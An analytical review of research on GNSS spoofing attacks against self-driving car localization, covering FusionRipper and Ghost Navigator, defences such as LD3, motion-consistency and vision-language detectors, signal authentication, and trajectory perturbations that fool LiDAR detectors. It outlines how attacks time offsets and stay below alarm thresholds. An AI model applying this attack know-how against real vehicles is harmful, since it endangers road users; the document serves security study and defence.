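An attacker outside the car can't read the filter's uncertainty, so Shen and colleagues designed an attack, FusionRipper, that infers it from how the car moves. The attacker follows the victim in another vehicle, first applying a small, constant false offset and watching the victim's position in its lane. Most of the time the LiDAR locator cancels the offset and the victim barely drifts. If the victim drifts noticeably, the filter is probably giving the satellite position unusually high weight. The attacker then increases the offset rapidly, before the LiDAR positions can pull the estimate back.

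Shen and colleagues tested this on six recordings: the Sunnyvale drive and five from KAIST Complex Urban, a South Korean dataset. Those five were the dataset's two usable highway drives and the three of its 18 city drives on which the filter's average uncertainty was lowest. They started the attack at every possible moment in each recording and counted how often it succeeded within two minutes. With the best settings for each recording, it succeeded at least 97% of the time for driving off the road and 91.3% for driving the wrong way, and took about half a minute on average. The attack could reach even a target of 10 metres in more than 91% of attempts, because little limits the error once the filter has rejected the LiDAR positions.

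The KAIST recordings came without the maps that Apollo's LiDAR locator needs, so the researchers replaced it with a perfect one, which always gave the true position with an ordinary level of uncertainty. They argue that this made the attack harder, which seems reasonable. But a perfect LiDAR locator had prevented every take-over in the synthetic data, so something other than LiDAR error must have made the KAIST drives vulnerable. This raises a question about their explanation. The most likely causes are noise in the real satellite and IMU data, and the attacker's ability to wait up to two minutes for a good moment rather than ten seconds.

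### What the success rates assume

The 97% figure depends on several conditions. The table compares the main result with other tests from the same paper. All rows except the last are for the Sunnyvale recording.

| Test | Off the road | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, best settings | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Rapidly growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |
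| Both stages, with expected position errors | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| Both stages, with three times those errors | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Both stages, with steering responding | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Settings chosen in advance (KAIST recordings) | 84.2% | 80.7% |

The researchers wrote the false positions directly into the data, with the uncertainty a receiver would normally report, instead of transmitting a signal. This is the largest gap between these tests and a real attack, in which the attacker would have to capture a moving car's receiver, hold on to it for two minutes and keep the signal quality normal throughout. The 97% is the chance that the filter fails once an attacker has done all that.

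The attacker also has to know the victim's position to within centimetres, since each false position is an offset from the true one. Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker would also be driving a self-driving car, with equally good sensors. They combined the position error of the attacker's car (5.4 centimetres), the error in measuring the distance to the victim (2 centimetres) and the receiver's error (1 centimetre) into a total of about 5.8 centimetres. An error of that size barely reduced the attack's success rate, but tripling it lowered the rate by 14 percentage points for making the victim drive off the road and by 23 for making it drive the wrong way. The 1 centimetre figure is optimistic because it comes from the receiver's data sheet, which describes its accuracy with genuine signals, not how precisely an attacker in a following car can control it with false ones. The researchers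 did not test errors of half a metre or more.

The attack's success also depends on two settings, and the best combination was different for each of the six recordings. A real attacker would not know it beforehand, so the researchers considered one who practises on other cars of the same model. They chose settings using four of the KAIST recordings and tested them on the fifth, which produced the lower success rates in the last row of the table. These rates are still high, and are probably the fairest of their figures for an attacker who can already control the receiver.

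It is also unclear how many systems the result applies to. The attack succeeded every time against two other Kalman filters, but these had errors of more than a metre in normal use, and random offsets also defeated them most of the time. Of the three filters, only Apollo's was accurate enough to drive with. Other companies may use the same design and would then share the weakness in principle, but their software isn't public.

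An announcement from the researchers' university, UC Irvine's *Security Vulnerability in Self-Driving Cars Unveils Achilles Heel of Sensor Fusion* (2020), leaves out most of these conditions. It quotes Shen as saying that attackers can "just tailgate a self-driving car for two minutes" and will succeed 97% of the time. That claim goes well beyond the evidence for what would happen on a real road.

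### Crashes in the simulator

In the recorded tests, the researchers had to calculate how the steering would have changed the sensor data, so they also ran closed-loop tests of the complete Apollo system in LGSVL, a driving simulator. Shen, Won and colleagues (2021) explain in *Demo* that an extra software component intercepted the simulator's satellite data and replaced it with false positions. In one run the car drifted left into a concrete barrier, and in the other it drifted right, went over the kerb and hit a stop sign.

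Apollo's perception software was running both times but did not prevent either crash, which supports the argument that obstacle detection cannot be relied on to compensate for a wrong position. But the car was moving at only 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, and the researchers had switched off the planner's response to traffic lights and stop signs so that the car would drive longer between stops. They also had to add artificial noise to the laser data because the simulator's data was too clean. Two runs under these conditions show that an error in the satellite data can lead to a collision, but not how often it would.

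### How companies responded

Before publishing, the researchers contacted 29 companies developing or testing self-driving cars. UC Irvine reported in August 2020 that 17 had replied that they were investigating, including one that was already working on a fix. A few companies said they already had some protection against spoofing. Shen thought such measures would make an attack harder but would not remove the underlying problem.

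These replies don't show whether any company's cars were vulnerable, because an investigation could also have found that a system was safe. In January 2021, when some companies had begun testing without anyone at the wheel, Shen and colleagues nonetheless recommended that they keep their safety drivers.

### Acceleration and speed

Shen and colleagues found little connection between the IMU's measurements and take-overs, which suggested that the car's motion doesn't matter much. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) challenged this with the finding that spoofing produced a take-over 16.7% of the time in turns where the car's speed and direction changed together, even though sensor noise hardly changed.

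Their explanation starts with the matrix F in the prediction step, which contains the car's acceleration. If the filter's estimate of the car's heading is slightly wrong, the error has little effect on the velocity update at a steady speed. When the car accelerates, the filter adds some of the acceleration in the wrong direction, so the heading error becomes a velocity error and then a position error. This makes the prediction less certain, so the filter relies more on outside measurements, including the satellite position.

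To study this without sensor noise, the researchers built a simulation, the Motion-Sensitive Analysis Framework (MSAF), with its own fusion filter. The filter tracked errors in 15 quantities, three each for position, velocity, orientation, constant accelerometer error and constant gyroscope error. Its gain for the satellite position rose as the car accelerated harder. In turns at different speeds, the gain first fell and then rose. The researchers also calculated a condition number, which measures how strongly small errors in the data can affect the solution. It climbed to nearly 900 as the car's speed rose to 15 metres per second (54 km/h), but stayed between about 40 and 60 when the car turned at different rates at constant speed.

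They then gave the filter a series of false positions, each 2 metres to the side. At low speed the fused position moved about 20% less than they expected. At 15 metres per second it moved about 15% more, and at higher speeds the excess levelled off at around 16%. An acceleration of 2 metres per second squared had a similar effect, and combining higher speed with sharper turning increased the deviation by up to 31%. At a steady 2 metres per second, the sharpness of the turn made almost no difference.

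Another test helps explain the pattern. Satellite receivers measure velocity as well as position, and when the researchers removed the velocity measurement from the filter, the deviation in the acceleration tests was always 16.68% above the expected value, almost exactly where it had levelled off at high speed. This suggests that the velocity measurement protects a slow car against false positions and that the protection fades as the car speeds up, although the researchers conclude only that velocity plays a crucial role.

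### The Ghost Navigator attack on three filters

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues designed two attacks based on these findings. One begins while the car is accelerating from a standstill or out of a turn, and the other while it is cruising at high speed on a straight road. Both skip the stage in which FusionRipper monitors for a drift.

They tried them on Apollo's own filter, which is the same kind of target as in the 2020 study, on the open-source system Shenlan, and on the filter they had written for MSAF. According to the project page, also titled *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), Apollo and MSAF use the satellite receiver's velocity and take the Earth's rotation into account, while Shenlan does neither.

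On a Baidu recording, the acceleration attack drove Apollo's fused position off the road in 98% of attempts and into the wrong lane in 92.7%. The rates for the cruising attack were 91% and 85%, respectively. Every attempt succeeded on the other recordings and on the other two filters.

These rates are less impressive than they look because the researchers first searched for the moment and settings that worked best, then ran 100 attempts at that moment. They had few moments to choose from. The Baidu recording contained three stretches of acceleration and three of steady driving, and another recording had only one steady stretch. They also gave the false positions an uncertainty at the bottom of the normal range, whereas Shen and colleagues had used the middle value. A low uncertainty raises the gain, so the filter gave the false positions more weight from the start.

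A direct comparison with FusionRipper was fairer, since both attacks began at random points and the researchers added large position errors to both. The results were:

| | Ghost Navigator | FusionRipper |
|---|---|---|
| Success, off the road | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Success, wrong way | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| Average time, off the road | 16.6 s (± 3.6) | 20.2 s (± 12.3) |
| Average time, wrong way | 21.8 s (± 2.9) | 24.5 s (± 13.2) |

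The new attack was only a few seconds faster on average, but its timing was much more predictable. FusionRipper sometimes had to wait more than a minute for the filter's uncertainty to rise, while the new attack never took longer than 32 seconds once it began.

The difference in success rates is harder to interpret, because much of it may come from how the comparison was set up. When Shen and colleagues tripled the position errors in their own tests, FusionRipper still succeeded 84.3% and 74.2% of the time, about as often as the new attack did here. FusionRipper did much worse when the new attack's developers tested it, though their test wasn't identical and seems to have also included a delay for the attacker's reaction time.

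### Tests on a real vehicle

Unlike its predecessor, the 2025 study used a real vehicle. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran Apollo on a small self-driving platform with a 32-beam LiDAR, on new roads at their institute that were not yet open to the public. The vehicle hit the kerb after false positions took over its localization, both when turning and when driving straight. The test combined real steering, real tyres and real noise in the LiDAR and IMU data, which neither the recordings nor the simulator had done.

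For legal reasons, the researchers still simulated the satellite spoofing by inserting false positions into the vehicle's data with software, so neither study tested capturing a receiver by radio. The platform also couldn't go faster than 4.5 metres per second, or about 16 km/h.

That limit matters for the claim about high speed. The researchers checked that claim against Apollo's filter using real driving data, and the deviation grew with speed as MSAF predicted, with an average error of 1.33%. But the data covered only 0.5 to 4.5 metres per second, so the evidence for speeds people would normally call high comes from simulation. According to the project page, spoofing a fast-moving car is also difficult in practice, so the team discounted higher speeds when choosing its attacks. The case for acceleration is stronger, because a car pulling away from a traffic light is moving slowly and is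 much easier to follow.

The paper also says its attack doesn't need a vehicle tailing the victim. An attacker who can predict where cars will pull away, such as at a junction, could perhaps wait there. However, the paper's threat model assumes the attacker continuously tracks the victim's speed and direction with cameras and LiDAR, and its tests of position errors assume the attacker measures the distance to the victim. Someone standing at a junction could do this only while the car stayed in view, and the attack took 17 to 22 seconds on average.

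Both attacks work by keeping each false position close enough to the current estimate to pass the filter's test. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) therefore cites them as evidence that a system may not be able to detect spoofing just by checking its own data for consistency. However, neither attack changes the camera images, and Shen, Luo and colleagues later used painted lane lines to detect and correct the error in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*.

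## Detecting and correcting a false position

When a car steers by a false position, it drifts off-centre in its lane, and its camera images show the drift. LD3, the defence Shen and colleagues developed against FusionRipper, checks for this by comparing two estimates of the car's distance from the lane's centre. One comes from looking up the fused position on the stored map, and the other from measuring the distance to the painted lines in the camera image.

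Suppose spoofing shifts the fused position 0.65 metres to the left, and the car steers right to compensate. According to the map, the car is now centred in its lane, but according to the camera it is 0.65 metres too far right.

Lane detectors also make mistakes, for instance where a lane splits, so LD3 doesn't react to a single mismatch. It uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which keeps a running total:

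Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |Dᵢ(fused) − Dᵢ(camera)| − b)

D is each source's estimate of the distance from the lane's centre, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. Shen and colleagues set b to 0.6 metres because the mismatch between sources never reached that in normal driving. They raised the alarm when the running total, S, exceeded 0.1. In the example, each comparison adds 0.05 to S, so the third one triggers the alarm. At 20 comparisons a second, that takes 0.15 seconds.

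LD3 detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks applied to four of the KAIST recordings and raised no false alarms. It did equally well on a 25-kilometre night drive with 98 attacked stretches and 98 normal ones. The perfect KAIST score is partly due to tuning, since the researchers chose the two settings that worked best on those same recordings.

The alarm came at an average deviation of less than 0.5 metres, even though a mismatch below 0.6 metres adds nothing to the total. This is probably because of how the researchers simulated the attack. They left the fused position displaced by the full error and also moved the camera's reading the same distance the other way, which made the mismatch twice the error. In a moving car, the fused position is the true position plus the error, so the mismatch would equal the error and LD3 would react at 0.6 to 0.7 metres, about where the wheels touch the line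 on these roads.

### Stopping in the lane

After an alarm, LD3 stops the car in its lane, braking at 4 metres per second squared. Shen and colleagues argue that pulling over would be riskier, because a car that doesn't know its position can't reliably find the roadside. But stopping from highway speed takes about seven seconds, and the car still has to steer during that time. When the researchers tried the simpler response of braking while steering by the fused position, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway recording reached their goal despite being detected.

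LD3 therefore feeds both sources into another small Kalman filter and trusts the one that has strayed less from the centre of the lane. The conference version of the paper gives the uncertainties as

R(fused) = λ √(ΣD(fused) / ΣD(camera)) + (1 − λ) P(fused)

R(camera) = λ √(ΣD(camera) / ΣD(fused)) + (1 − λ) P(camera)

The sums run over a recent window, P is each source's estimate of its own uncertainty, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If the fused position has strayed four times as far as the camera's, its ratio term is 2 and the camera's is 0.5, so the filter gives more weight to the camera. With this rule, four of the 562 attacks briefly pushed the car over a lane line, and every one ended with the car stopped inside its lane.

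The closed-loop tests, which don't double the error, support this result. In 40 simulator runs with LD3, ten in each of four scenarios, the car always stopped in its lane, with an average maximum deviation of 0.43 to 0.69 metres depending on the road and the speed. Without LD3, it left the road or hit something. The researchers also drove a small research vehicle at 2 and 4 metres per second along a lane marked in a car park. It stopped within 10 centimetres of the centre with LD3, but when LD3 was off, it went more than 2.2 metres off-centre before someone pressed the emergency button.

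In the vehicle test, the researchers calculated the lane measurement from the map and the unaltered position instead of using a camera, because Autoware's lane detector reported lines only as pixels. The test shows that the car can stop safely if it has a correct lane measurement, but not that a camera would supply one.

The weighting rule may also have a weakness. If an attack grows slowly enough for the steering to keep up, the false position stays near the lane's centre while the camera correctly shows the car off to one side. The camera then looks like the faulty source because its position is farther from the centre. The simulator and vehicle tests used an attack that reached 2 metres in ten seconds, so they don't show how LD3 would handle a slower one.

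### Attacks on the lane detector

A defence that relies on lane detection gives attackers a new target. Earlier research had shown that a road patch made to look like dirt can distort the lane lines that a neural network detects. Shen and colleagues applied the average effect of 40 such attacks to LD3's camera input. The car's maximum deviation from the lane centre averaged 0.08 metres, and it came to rest 0.02 metres from the centre.

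The patch has so little effect because LD3 steers by the camera only after it has raised an alarm. The attacker has to trigger the alarm first, and by then the car is already braking. But the attacker has made the car stop in a live traffic lane, which is safe only if the driver behind has kept enough distance.

An attacker who knows LD3's settings could instead keep the mismatch just below the alarm level. Shen and colleagues calculated that this allows a deviation of 0.7 metres. If the attacker also knows where the lane detector tends to err, the limit rises to between 0.82 and 0.99 metres for an average error, and up to 1.29 metres for a rare one. They consider the defence successful because a vehicle had to deviate by 1.3 metres to leave the local roads in their recordings. On an urban lane 2.7 metres wide, however, a deviation of less than half a metre is enough to cross the line, and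 LD3 would not react to it.

The researchers did not test a simultaneous attack on the position and the lane detector. They argue that it would be very hard to coordinate, since a FusionRipper attacker can't predict where the fusion filter will fail and so wouldn't know where to put the patch. They also argue that an attacker couldn't reliably exploit roads without lane lines, where LD3 switches off. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts succeeded on such stretches, and the attacker had no control over which ones.

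The later Ghost Navigator attack weakens both arguments. It starts when a car accelerates from a standstill or out of a turn. Cars do this predictably at junctions, which often have no lane lines. The attack took 17 to 22 seconds on average, so most cars would be back between painted lines before it finished.

### Correcting the position instead of stopping

*GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that also uses a camera and a map, but is designed to keep the car driving. The system compares the camera's distance to the lane line with the distance implied by the GPS position before fusion. A neural network trained on normal driving predicts how this difference should develop, and the system flags an attack when the prediction error is large. It then discards the GPS position and estimates a new one from the motion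 sensors, the camera and the map.

They tested a constant offset and an offset that grows exponentially from almost nothing. For the growing one, the results were:

| Detector | Share of false positions detected | Share of alarms that were correct | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 90% | 98% | 0.6 s |
| Isolation forest (a standard anomaly detector) | 87% | 94% | 0.8 s |
| CUSUM | 85% | 73% | 0.9 s |

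About a quarter of the CUSUM alarms were false, while LD3, which uses the same kind of test, had no false alarms. Shen and colleagues said they checked the fused position because raw GPS is noisy enough to cause false alarms by itself. The difference is consistent with that explanation, although the two methods were tested on different data.

The correction reduced the average position error from 4.8 to 0.36 metres in the CARLA driving simulator, and from 2.9 to about 0.3 metres on nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. Most of the remaining error in CARLA was along the road, as expected, because a lane line looks much the same 10 metres further on. Chen and colleagues conclude that the car could stay in its lane, but they measured the accuracy of the position estimate, not where a car steering by it would end up.

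Critics of LD3 object that it stops the car when other sensors could take over from GPS. This is a fair objection for a car on a busy motorway. But their own method relies entirely on the camera for the sideways correction after an alarm, and they didn't test it against a false lane line. Stopping looks more sensible if the camera might also be under attack.

### Comparing the position with the car's motion

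Lane lines can be worn, covered in snow or missing. Speed and rotation sensors work on any road, and an attacker can't alter them with false satellite signals. A car with speed v, acceleration a and heading ψ should move by

Δp(motion) = (vΔt + ½aΔt²) · (cos ψ, sin ψ)

in a short time Δt. The satellite receiver gives its own version of this movement, which is the difference between two successive positions. The detector subtracts one from the other:

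r = Δp(GNSS) − Δp(motion)

Without an attack, r, the difference between the car's reported and expected positions, contains only sensor noise. A sudden jump of 10 metres is obvious immediately, but a slow drift may not be. For example, an attacker might move the reported position of a car driving straight another 0.3 metres to the left every second. If sensor noise is negligible, a detector that checks each second separately and reacts to any mismatch above 1 metre will miss this drift. A detector that subtracts an allowance of 0.1 metres from each second's mismatch and adds up the rest will react in the sixth second, when the total first exceeds 1 metre.

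| Time (s) | Mismatch in that second (m) | Total position error (m) | Accumulated total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 (alarm) |

The single-second check never detects the attack, and the accumulating check detects it only after six seconds. By then the position is off by 1.8 metres, twice the deviation needed to leave a typical local road. If the attacker shifts the position by only 0.1 metres per second, the allowance offsets the entire drift, and the error reaches 6 metres undetected after a minute.

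A smaller allowance would catch more attacks, but it would also flag ordinary sensor errors. A one-degree error in the measured heading moves this car's predicted position sideways by 0.24 metres every second, almost as fast as the attack. Shen and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared LD3 with SAVIOR, a detector for drones and small robots that predicts movement from a model of the vehicle. On a recording with many turns, a model of the same kind was wrong by an average of 1.08 metres after one second, and SAVIOR did only slightly better than guessing. Motion checks are therefore better suited to detecting large errors than the half-metre errors that matter inside a lane.

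### Wrong-turn, overshoot and stop attacks

Many tests of motion checks use attacks on navigation, where the errors are large. Researchers usually divide them by how the false movement differs from the real one:

| Attack | Real movement | Movement reported by GNSS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-turn, or turn-by-turn | The car follows its route | A different path, such as a left turn instead of a right |
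| Overshoot | The car is moving | The car is standing still |
| Stop | The car is standing still | The car is moving |

In an overshoot attack, the navigation software places the car short of a junction it is already passing, so the car is likely to overshoot the junction.

Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, tested all three on recordings that Honda's research institute made around San Francisco. A small neural network predicted the car's movement from its speed and heading ten times a second. The system raised an alarm if GPS differed from the prediction by more than 1.79 metres, the largest difference found in unspoofed data. This limit is very loose, since a car at 14 metres per second travels only 1.4 metres between readings.

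A tighter test for catching smaller shifts uses an adaptive version of DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups similar data points and treats isolated ones as noise. The adaptive version keeps a single group of normal mismatches and flags any mismatch more than five standard deviations from the running average. It updates the average and standard deviation only with readings it classifies as normal.

| Attack | False positions detected | Genuine positions wrongly flagged |
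|---|---|---|
| Turn-by-turn | 100% | 1.4% |
| Stop | 98.9% | 0% |
| Overshoot | 99.2% | 0% |
| Repeated small steps | 100% | 0.8% |

Mohammadi and colleagues also report an accuracy of 98.38% for the small steps. This can't be right, because the detector correctly classified 100% of the false positions and 99.18% of the genuine ones, so its accuracy must be at least 99.18%. They didn't compare their method with any other detector.

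Even these small false-alarm rates may be too high. At ten readings a second, a rate of 0.8% produces about five false alarms per minute of normal driving. A car could not make an emergency stop each time, so it would need a further rule, such as waiting for several alarms in a row.

Each "small" step moved the position by 1.41 metres, more than the 0.9 metres that FusionRipper needs to push a car off a local road. Together, the 101 steps moved it by about 141 metres. The adaptive test still checks each mismatch separately rather than adding them up, so it caught these steps because its limit was tighter. A slower drift that stayed within five standard deviations would pass, and the detector would then include it in its estimate of normal driving.

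### Checking manoeuvres on video

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* uses the same three categories but adds video. A vision-language model, a neural network that processes images together with text, receives up to 12 frames from the last four seconds and a sentence describing how speed, acceleration and rate of turn have changed. It classifies the manoeuvre as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopped, and the system compares this with the movement in the GNSS data.

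The researchers trained two models on about 800 short clips from Tokyo and tested them on their own recordings from Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where people drive on the other side of the road. Before training, the models identified the right manoeuvre 23% to 32% of the time. After training, both reached 95%. Without the video, accuracy fell to between 82% and 86%. The images therefore helped, but most of the information came from the motion sensors.

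Both models detected all ten wrong turns and all 20 clips with a stop attack. For overshoot attacks, one detected 56 of 60 clips and the other 53. Most of the misses came from a basic error, in which the model classified a moving car as stopped. The system already compares the GNSS speed with the car's own speed sensor and calls the model only to confirm a disagreement, so the speed sensor alone would have been enough to detect a frozen position. The video is more useful for turns, although ten turns are too few to establish a reliable detection rate.

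These models take around half a second per clip on a server with two high-end graphics processors. The system therefore skips the model while speed and direction are steady, which cut calls to 14% of the original number and the average time to about 70 milliseconds. A slow drift may not trigger a call, and the paper places such attacks outside its main scope. The system could detect an attack that sends a car down the wrong street but isn't designed to detect one that pushes the car out of its lane.

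### Accumulating weak evidence

Two detectors from Beijing University of Technology are designed to catch slow drifts. Both divide the mismatch r by its normal variation and pass the result to a "liquid" neural network, which adjusts how quickly it responds and forgets according to its input. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) use the mismatch over the last ten readings, along with how fast it is changing and whether that change is speeding up. Their later version, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026), also keeps a running total of above-normal mismatches, as in the worked example, and confirms an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row.

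They trained both on the largest part of AV-GPS, a public set of vehicle recordings made under normal and spoofed conditions. They then tested both on held-out drives from that part, on drives at a new location partly under trees, and on one short continuous drive with two attacks.

| Test | Earlier model: missed / false alarms | Later model: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out drives | 4.3% / 0.9% | 15.2% / 0.3% |
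| New location | 0.1% / 12.6% | 4.6% / 1.3% |
| Continuous drive | 2.7% / 3.2% | 17.0% / 12.7% |

These figures are shares of individual readings. Neither model is better in every test. The earlier model gave a false alarm for one in eight genuine readings at the new location. The later model solved that problem but had almost the same false-alarm rate on the continuous drive. It also failed to confirm one of the four attacks at the new location.

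Simpler methods were often competitive. At the new location, an ordinary convolutional network had fewer false alarms than the earlier liquid model (9.0%) and missed no attacks. On the continuous drive, a detector based on a Kalman filter found both attacks with no false alarms, taking an average of 25.5 seconds compared with 35 for the later liquid model.

The best evidence for accumulation comes from a test in which Sabir and colleagues removed the running total from the later model. On the held-out drives, the share of spoofed readings the model detected fell from 85% to 12%, it missed half of the attacks entirely, and the average detection delay rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds. Accumulation seems essential for detecting gradual attacks, at least in this design.

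Even with the running total, detection can be too slow for lane keeping. The fastest FusionRipper attack in the LD3 tests took ten seconds to move the position by 2 metres. An alarm after 3.5 seconds might be early enough, but the later model took 19 seconds to raise one at the new location, and by then the car would already have left its lane.

### Edited coordinates and real signals

Most of these attacks were simulated by altering data, without involving a satellite receiver. Chen and colleagues added offsets to GPS data, and Mohammadi and colleagues shifted coordinates in the Honda recordings. The vision-language team mirrored the path of each turn and fitted it to real streets, held the reported position of moving cars fixed, and made parked cars appear to move slowly about 20 metres north. LD3's tests also used inserted errors.

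Editing lets researchers repeat an attack hundreds of times with a known right answer, but it leaves out the moment when false signals take over a receiver. During the takeover, the receiver might lose its position for a while, report unusual uncertainty, or track a mixture of real and false signals. Some of these effects would make detection easier. In the navigation study by Zeng and colleagues, for instance, the phone lost its signal for about 30 seconds as the attack began. But a messy takeover could also be harder to detect if it resembled the ordinary disturbance to reception between tall buildings. The detection rates above therefore apply to an attacker with perfect control over the reported position.

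In *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) present a detector that compares the satellite position with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, and uses motion sensors to smooth the path between them. They collected data from Android phones under real attacks at Jammertest 2024, a test event in Norway where participants can legally expose their equipment to jamming and spoofing. When set to give few false alarms, their detector caught up to three times as many attacks as the methods they compared it with.

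Network positions don't drift over time as motion sensors do, so they can expose a slow attack once it has built up a large error. But they fluctuate more than satellite positions, which makes them unsuitable for detecting a one-metre error within a lane. The detector also assumes that the attacker can block the networks but not imitate them.

### Signed satellite signals

Authentication lets the receiver reject forged data before it calculates a position, whereas the methods described so far accept the false signal and look for its consequences. Galileo has run an authentication service called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication) since July 2025. The satellite sends its navigation message with a short code calculated from the message and a secret key, and reveals the key a little later. The receiver checks that the key is genuine and then recalculates the code to check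 that it matches. A forger can't produce the right code in time because the key is still secret when the code is due. Anyone can produce the code once the key is public, so the receiver also needs its own roughly correct clock to tell whether a code arrived too late.

Few self-driving cars benefit from OSNMA so far because, according to the vision-language paper, the vast majority of those on the road have older receivers that can't process the signatures.

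Even a car with a suitable receiver is only partly protected, because OSNMA doesn't authenticate the ranging signal. Liu and Papadimitratos point out that an attacker can replay or relay authenticated signals. The signatures remain valid because the message is unchanged. If the attacker delays each satellite's signal by a different amount, the receiver measures false distances and calculates a position the attacker has chosen.

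CHIMERA, an authentication protocol designed for GPS, protects the ranging signal, which makes a false one much harder to generate. It can't fully rule out relaying, since a relayed signal is a copy of a real one. A car with authenticated signals would therefore still need to check its position against its cameras and motion sensors.

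## False position and route data as input to neural networks

In the attacks described so far, the false position goes to a fusion filter, a planner or a navigation app. Driving systems also feed position data into neural networks. A small change to the input, chosen to exploit what a network has learned, can make its output badly wrong. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and usually make it by altering the pixels of an image or the points of a laser scan. A false position might have a similar effect without any change to the raw camera or laser data. It could distort the scan that an object detector receives, or shift the route that an end-to-end model follows.

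### How a false trajectory bends a laser scan

To correct a LiDAR sweep for the car's movement, software works out where each slice of the scan would appear from a single viewpoint, a step called motion compensation. For a point straight ahead of a car driving in a straight line, this is just an addition:

corrected distance = measured distance + distance driven since the sweep began

Suppose the flat rear of a parked van is 10 metres ahead when the sweep begins. The car is driving at 14 metres per second, and the laser reaches the van 0.05 seconds later, when the car has moved 0.7 metres. The LiDAR measures 9.3 metres, and the software adds 0.7 and correctly places the van at 10 metres. If the trajectory wrongly puts the car's movement at 0.8 metres, the software places the van at 10.1 metres.

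That error moves the van but doesn't change its shape. To bend the van, the error has to change while the laser is crossing it. If the sweep consists of 100 slices, a van 2 metres wide fills about three of them. With errors of 10 centimetres in alternating directions, the result is:

| Part of the van | Measured distance (m) | True movement (m) | False movement (m) | Corrected distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
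| Left | 9.31 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 10.10 |
| Middle | 9.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 9.90 |
| Right | 9.29 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 10.10 |

The detector's input now shows a van with a ridge down its back that sticks out by 20 centimetres. Errors in the car's heading swing each slice sideways, and the shift grows with distance. At 30 metres, an error of 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) moves a point by 30 centimetres.

A constant position error has no effect on the scan, because the software uses only the movement since the sweep began. If the car's estimated position is off by 2 metres throughout the sweep, the flat rear of a van still appears flat in the scan.

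### What errors of ten centimetres did to two detectors

Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, attacked object detectors by altering the trajectory used to correct LiDAR scans. Because the corrected scan is a mathematical function of the trajectory, they could calculate how a small change in the car's position or orientation at each slice of the scan would affect the detector's errors. They then changed the trajectory to increase those errors, by no more than 10 centimetres in position and 0.01 in each entry of the orientation matrix (roughly 0.01 radians).

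They used scans from nuScenes, which are already corrected for the distortion caused by the car's motion, so they first had to put that distortion back. They estimated the car's movement between recorded positions, cut each scan into 100 slices and moved each slice to where a LiDAR on the moving car would have measured it. Then they corrected the scan again using the false trajectory.

The main target was PointRCNN, a detector that works directly on the laser points. The table gives its average precision for the easiest category of cars, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many real cars a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. Without any trajectory error, PointRCNN scored 47.4.

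| What was wrong in the trajectory | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 17.0 | 11.7 |
| Position, with the error varying smoothly | none reported | 12.5 |
| Orientation | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Both | 5.7 | 0.2 |

Random position errors alone lowered the detector's score by 30 points, and carefully chosen errors lowered it by only another five. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of choosing the errors, since about a third of the random ones were larger than the 10 centimetres allowed in the attack. Even so, PointRCNN's main problem seems to be with ragged scans in general, so an attacker wouldn't need to know much about the detector. This also suggests that training a detector on badly corrected scans might remove much of the weakness.

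PointRCNN performed poorly on this data even without an attack, scoring about 2 for cars more than 30 metres away. The results for PointPillar++, a better detector that sorts the points into vertical columns, are more informative. Li and colleagues reused the false trajectories they had calculated for PointRCNN, with errors in both position and orientation. The score for cars fell from 80.0 to 45.0, and the score for pedestrians from 66.9 to 18.6. Scores for pedestrians and motorcycles fell most, probably because so few laser points land on them. There are no random-error results for this detector, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from the choice of errors. The scores fell furthest when a detection had to be within half a metre of the object's centre, so some of the loss came from boxes in slightly the wrong place.

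### Could satellite spoofing produce such a trajectory?

Li and colleagues present their attack as possible through satellite spoofing, but they changed the trajectory in software, without using a receiver, fusion filter or vehicle. They argue that a filter would reject errors of several metres but let through errors of a few tens of centimetres. The Apollo experiments partly support this. Even with noise-free data, which favoured the defence, the first false satellite position moved Apollo's fused estimate by about 6 centimetres.

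Timing is a bigger problem, because the attack sets a separate error for each of the 100 slices in a sweep that lasts a tenth of a second or less, and satellite positions arrive far more slowly. In Mohammadi and colleagues' detection study, for example, the readings came ten times a second, or about once per sweep. Between readings, the trajectory comes mainly from the IMU, which false satellite signals don't reach. A spoofed reading would therefore most likely put a single step into the scan and shift everything measured after it by the same few centimetres. Only an object that the laser was crossing at that moment would change shape.

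The attack was weaker when it had fewer slices to adjust. With position errors only, PointRCNN's score rose from 8.7 with 1,000 slices per sweep to 11.7 with 100 and 17.0 with 25. Li and colleagues did not test as few as one or two slices, which is what spoofing might realistically control. Keeping the points near their true positions also weakened the attack. Cutting the average change to the scan by about 90% raised the score under the full attack from 0.2 to 21.8.

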